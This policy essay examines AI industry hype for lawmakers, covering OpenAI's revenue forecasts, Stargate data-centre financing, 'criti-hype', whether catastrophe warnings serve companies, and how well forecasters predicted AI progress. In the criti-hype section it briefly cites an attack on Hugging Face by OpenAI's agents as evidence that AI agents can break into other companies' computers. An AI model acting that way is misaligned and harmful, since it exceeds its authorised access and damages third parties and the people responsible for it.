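OpenAI soon used the number as a forecast. On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that the company had told investors in its latest funding round that it expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, 20% less than the company had hoped for, according to Landymore. OpenAI would have had to grow by 40% in December to meet its forecast. Forlini (2026) also covered the slowdown in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing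 debut*.

OpenAI's revenue matters to regulators because it affects who has power over the company. OpenAI committed in 2025 to spend $600 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026). That equals less than nine years of revenue at $70 billion a year, but 12 years at $50 billion. The less OpenAI earns from customers, the more it needs investors and lenders, who can attach conditions to their money. An official who relied on the September headline would have underestimated the influence of those investors and lenders.

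### What Stargate had financed and built

When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. President Trump presented the plan at the White House. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, replied within a day that the partners didn't have the money.

Crusoe, a data centre company, had started building the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, seven months before the announcement. By May 2025, Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, had arranged about $15 billion for the buildings. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would also buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for the site. Together, the buildings and chips would come to about 11% of the $500 billion.

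In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI's new venture had yet to complete a deal for a data centre. By late September the first part of the Abilene site was running, and OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had chosen five more sites. They said this brought their planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, though most of that investment had yet to be made.

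Eight months after the January announcement, a lawmaker who had treated it as existing capacity would have greatly overestimated what had been built. Believing Musk would also have misled lawmakers, because a very large data centre in Texas was by then training models.

The Stargate announcement was also a poor guide to who owned the data center in Abilene. None of the four companies it named as initial investors had built the site. Crusoe and the two investment firms owned the buildings, Oracle leased them and supplied the chips, and OpenAI used the computing power. A regulator would have needed the leases to find out who could shut the site down.

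Other announced deals have shrunk before any money was paid. Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI became $30 billion. "Up to" allowed for a smaller sum, so neither company had necessarily misled anyone. But headlines tend to use the largest number, and an official who adds up those figures will count a lot of money that nobody has promised to pay.

### Do critics repeat the industry's exaggerations?

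Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech who studies technology and society, argues that critics of a technology often exaggerate it as much as its sellers do. He calls this "criti-hype", which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises as criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. For example, if a company advertises software that can read people's emotions, and a critic warns that governments will soon read everyone's emotions, both assume that the software works.

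*To Be, Or Not To Be?* cites the example of Jeff Merkley, a US senator who worried in 2021 that emotion recognition would help governments spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. There is strong evidence that people don't express emotions uniformly, so the software may well fail at this. A law based on Merkley's fear might stop the police using the software at protests but leave employers free to reject job applicants based on its results. It could also help the manufacturers, since a senator would have endorsed their claim that the product works.

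Campaigners avoided this mistake in the European Union. Early drafts of the AI Act focused on AI that might manipulate people's emotions on a mass scale, but campaigners got lawmakers to pay more attention to the harm that unreliable emotion recognition was already doing.

Vinsel's argument works well for products like these, whose basic claims are weak. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast on which he appeared, extends it to fears about advanced AI. The argument is less convincing there because some abilities that critics once treated as fantasy now exist, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. A warning in 2023 about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers might have been criti-hype at the time, but it turned out to be useful.

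### Do warnings of catastrophe help the companies?

Some critics suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. A developer that says its technology could end humanity also tells investors that the technology is powerful. Its executives become the experts whom governments consult, and they can discuss future dangers instead of present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who go from praising AI's potential to warning about it. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Sam Altman's ventures, which offers an identity system for a world full of AI, so Altman can profit from both the problem and a proposed solution.

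Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into steps and find most of them unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted both investment and concern. They add that companies with dangerous products have typically played down the danger, as the tobacco industry did. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. The complaint, if accurate, is evidence against the idea that the company wanted to publicize the danger.

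Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so the paper isn't from a neutral party. It also does little to rule out a weaker version of the critics' claim, that companies have learned to benefit from warnings they didn't invent. OpenAI's later support for a stronger SB 53, which might hinder its competitors, would fit that version.

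Companies have also issued warnings that are unlikely to be marketing. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose an "existential risk" to humanity, as Mills noted in September. Companies list risks in a prospectus largely because shareholders may sue them for omitting serious ones. This suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought the warning worth including, though it doesn't show that the warning is correct.

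A company's motive is weak evidence about whether its warning is true. Oil companies would profit from a cold winter, but that doesn't help anyone predict one. If Altman says that a model is dangerous, officials can ask for the test results and, separately, ask what OpenAI would gain from the rule he proposes.

### Who has predicted AI progress well?

The recent record doesn't support the idea that AI companies usually exaggerate what their models will soon be able to do, so lawmakers can't safely discount their forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little.

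Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. The leaders still exaggerated, but the sceptics made larger mistakes.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he suggested that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Todd has written for years about the possibility of rapid progress, so he might be inclined to favour this conclusion, but anyone can check the scores.

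Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that worry governments most, where models beat the median forecast on a test by 20 percentage points.

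Company leaders' good record of predicting AI capabilities doesn't make their financial forecasts reliable. OpenAI's revenue forecast in October looked badly wrong by the end of November. But people who doubted that AI companies would earn much made worse predictions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. The total exceeds the $90 billion forecast even after allowing for the accounting dispute. Taking 10% off Anthropic's reported $65 billion and adding the lower figure of $50 billion for OpenAI gives more than $108 billion.

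### Believing everything and dismissing everything

CFG's think-tank report *Beyond the AI Hype* concludes that real breakthroughs and speculative hype coexist. Lawmakers often hear both in a single speech by one executive. It is tempting to accept or reject all of it, because checking a benchmark, a set of accounts and a construction loan may require three different specialists.

A lawmaker who believed every claim about OpenAI in early October 2026 might have concluded that it earned $70 billion a year, had $500 billion of data centres coming and needed freedom from regulation to beat China. Those claims would imply that the company hardly depended on its investors and that there was little time to ask about them.

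A lawmaker who dismissed everything as hype might have expected the industry to collapse before any law took effect, and so seen no reason to hire technical staff or ask for a developer's contracts. *Big bang, low bar* objects to dismissing catastrophic risks this way, and criticises a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A 1% chance of an accident that would kill a million people is, on average, as bad as the certain loss of 10,000 lives, so a lawmaker who thinks a disaster very unlikely may still want to know who could prevent it.

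*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in 2024 Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords also accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

A government that underestimates a company can also miss its chance to act. Britain's deadline for reviewing Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had passed long before ChatGPT made OpenAI's importance obvious.
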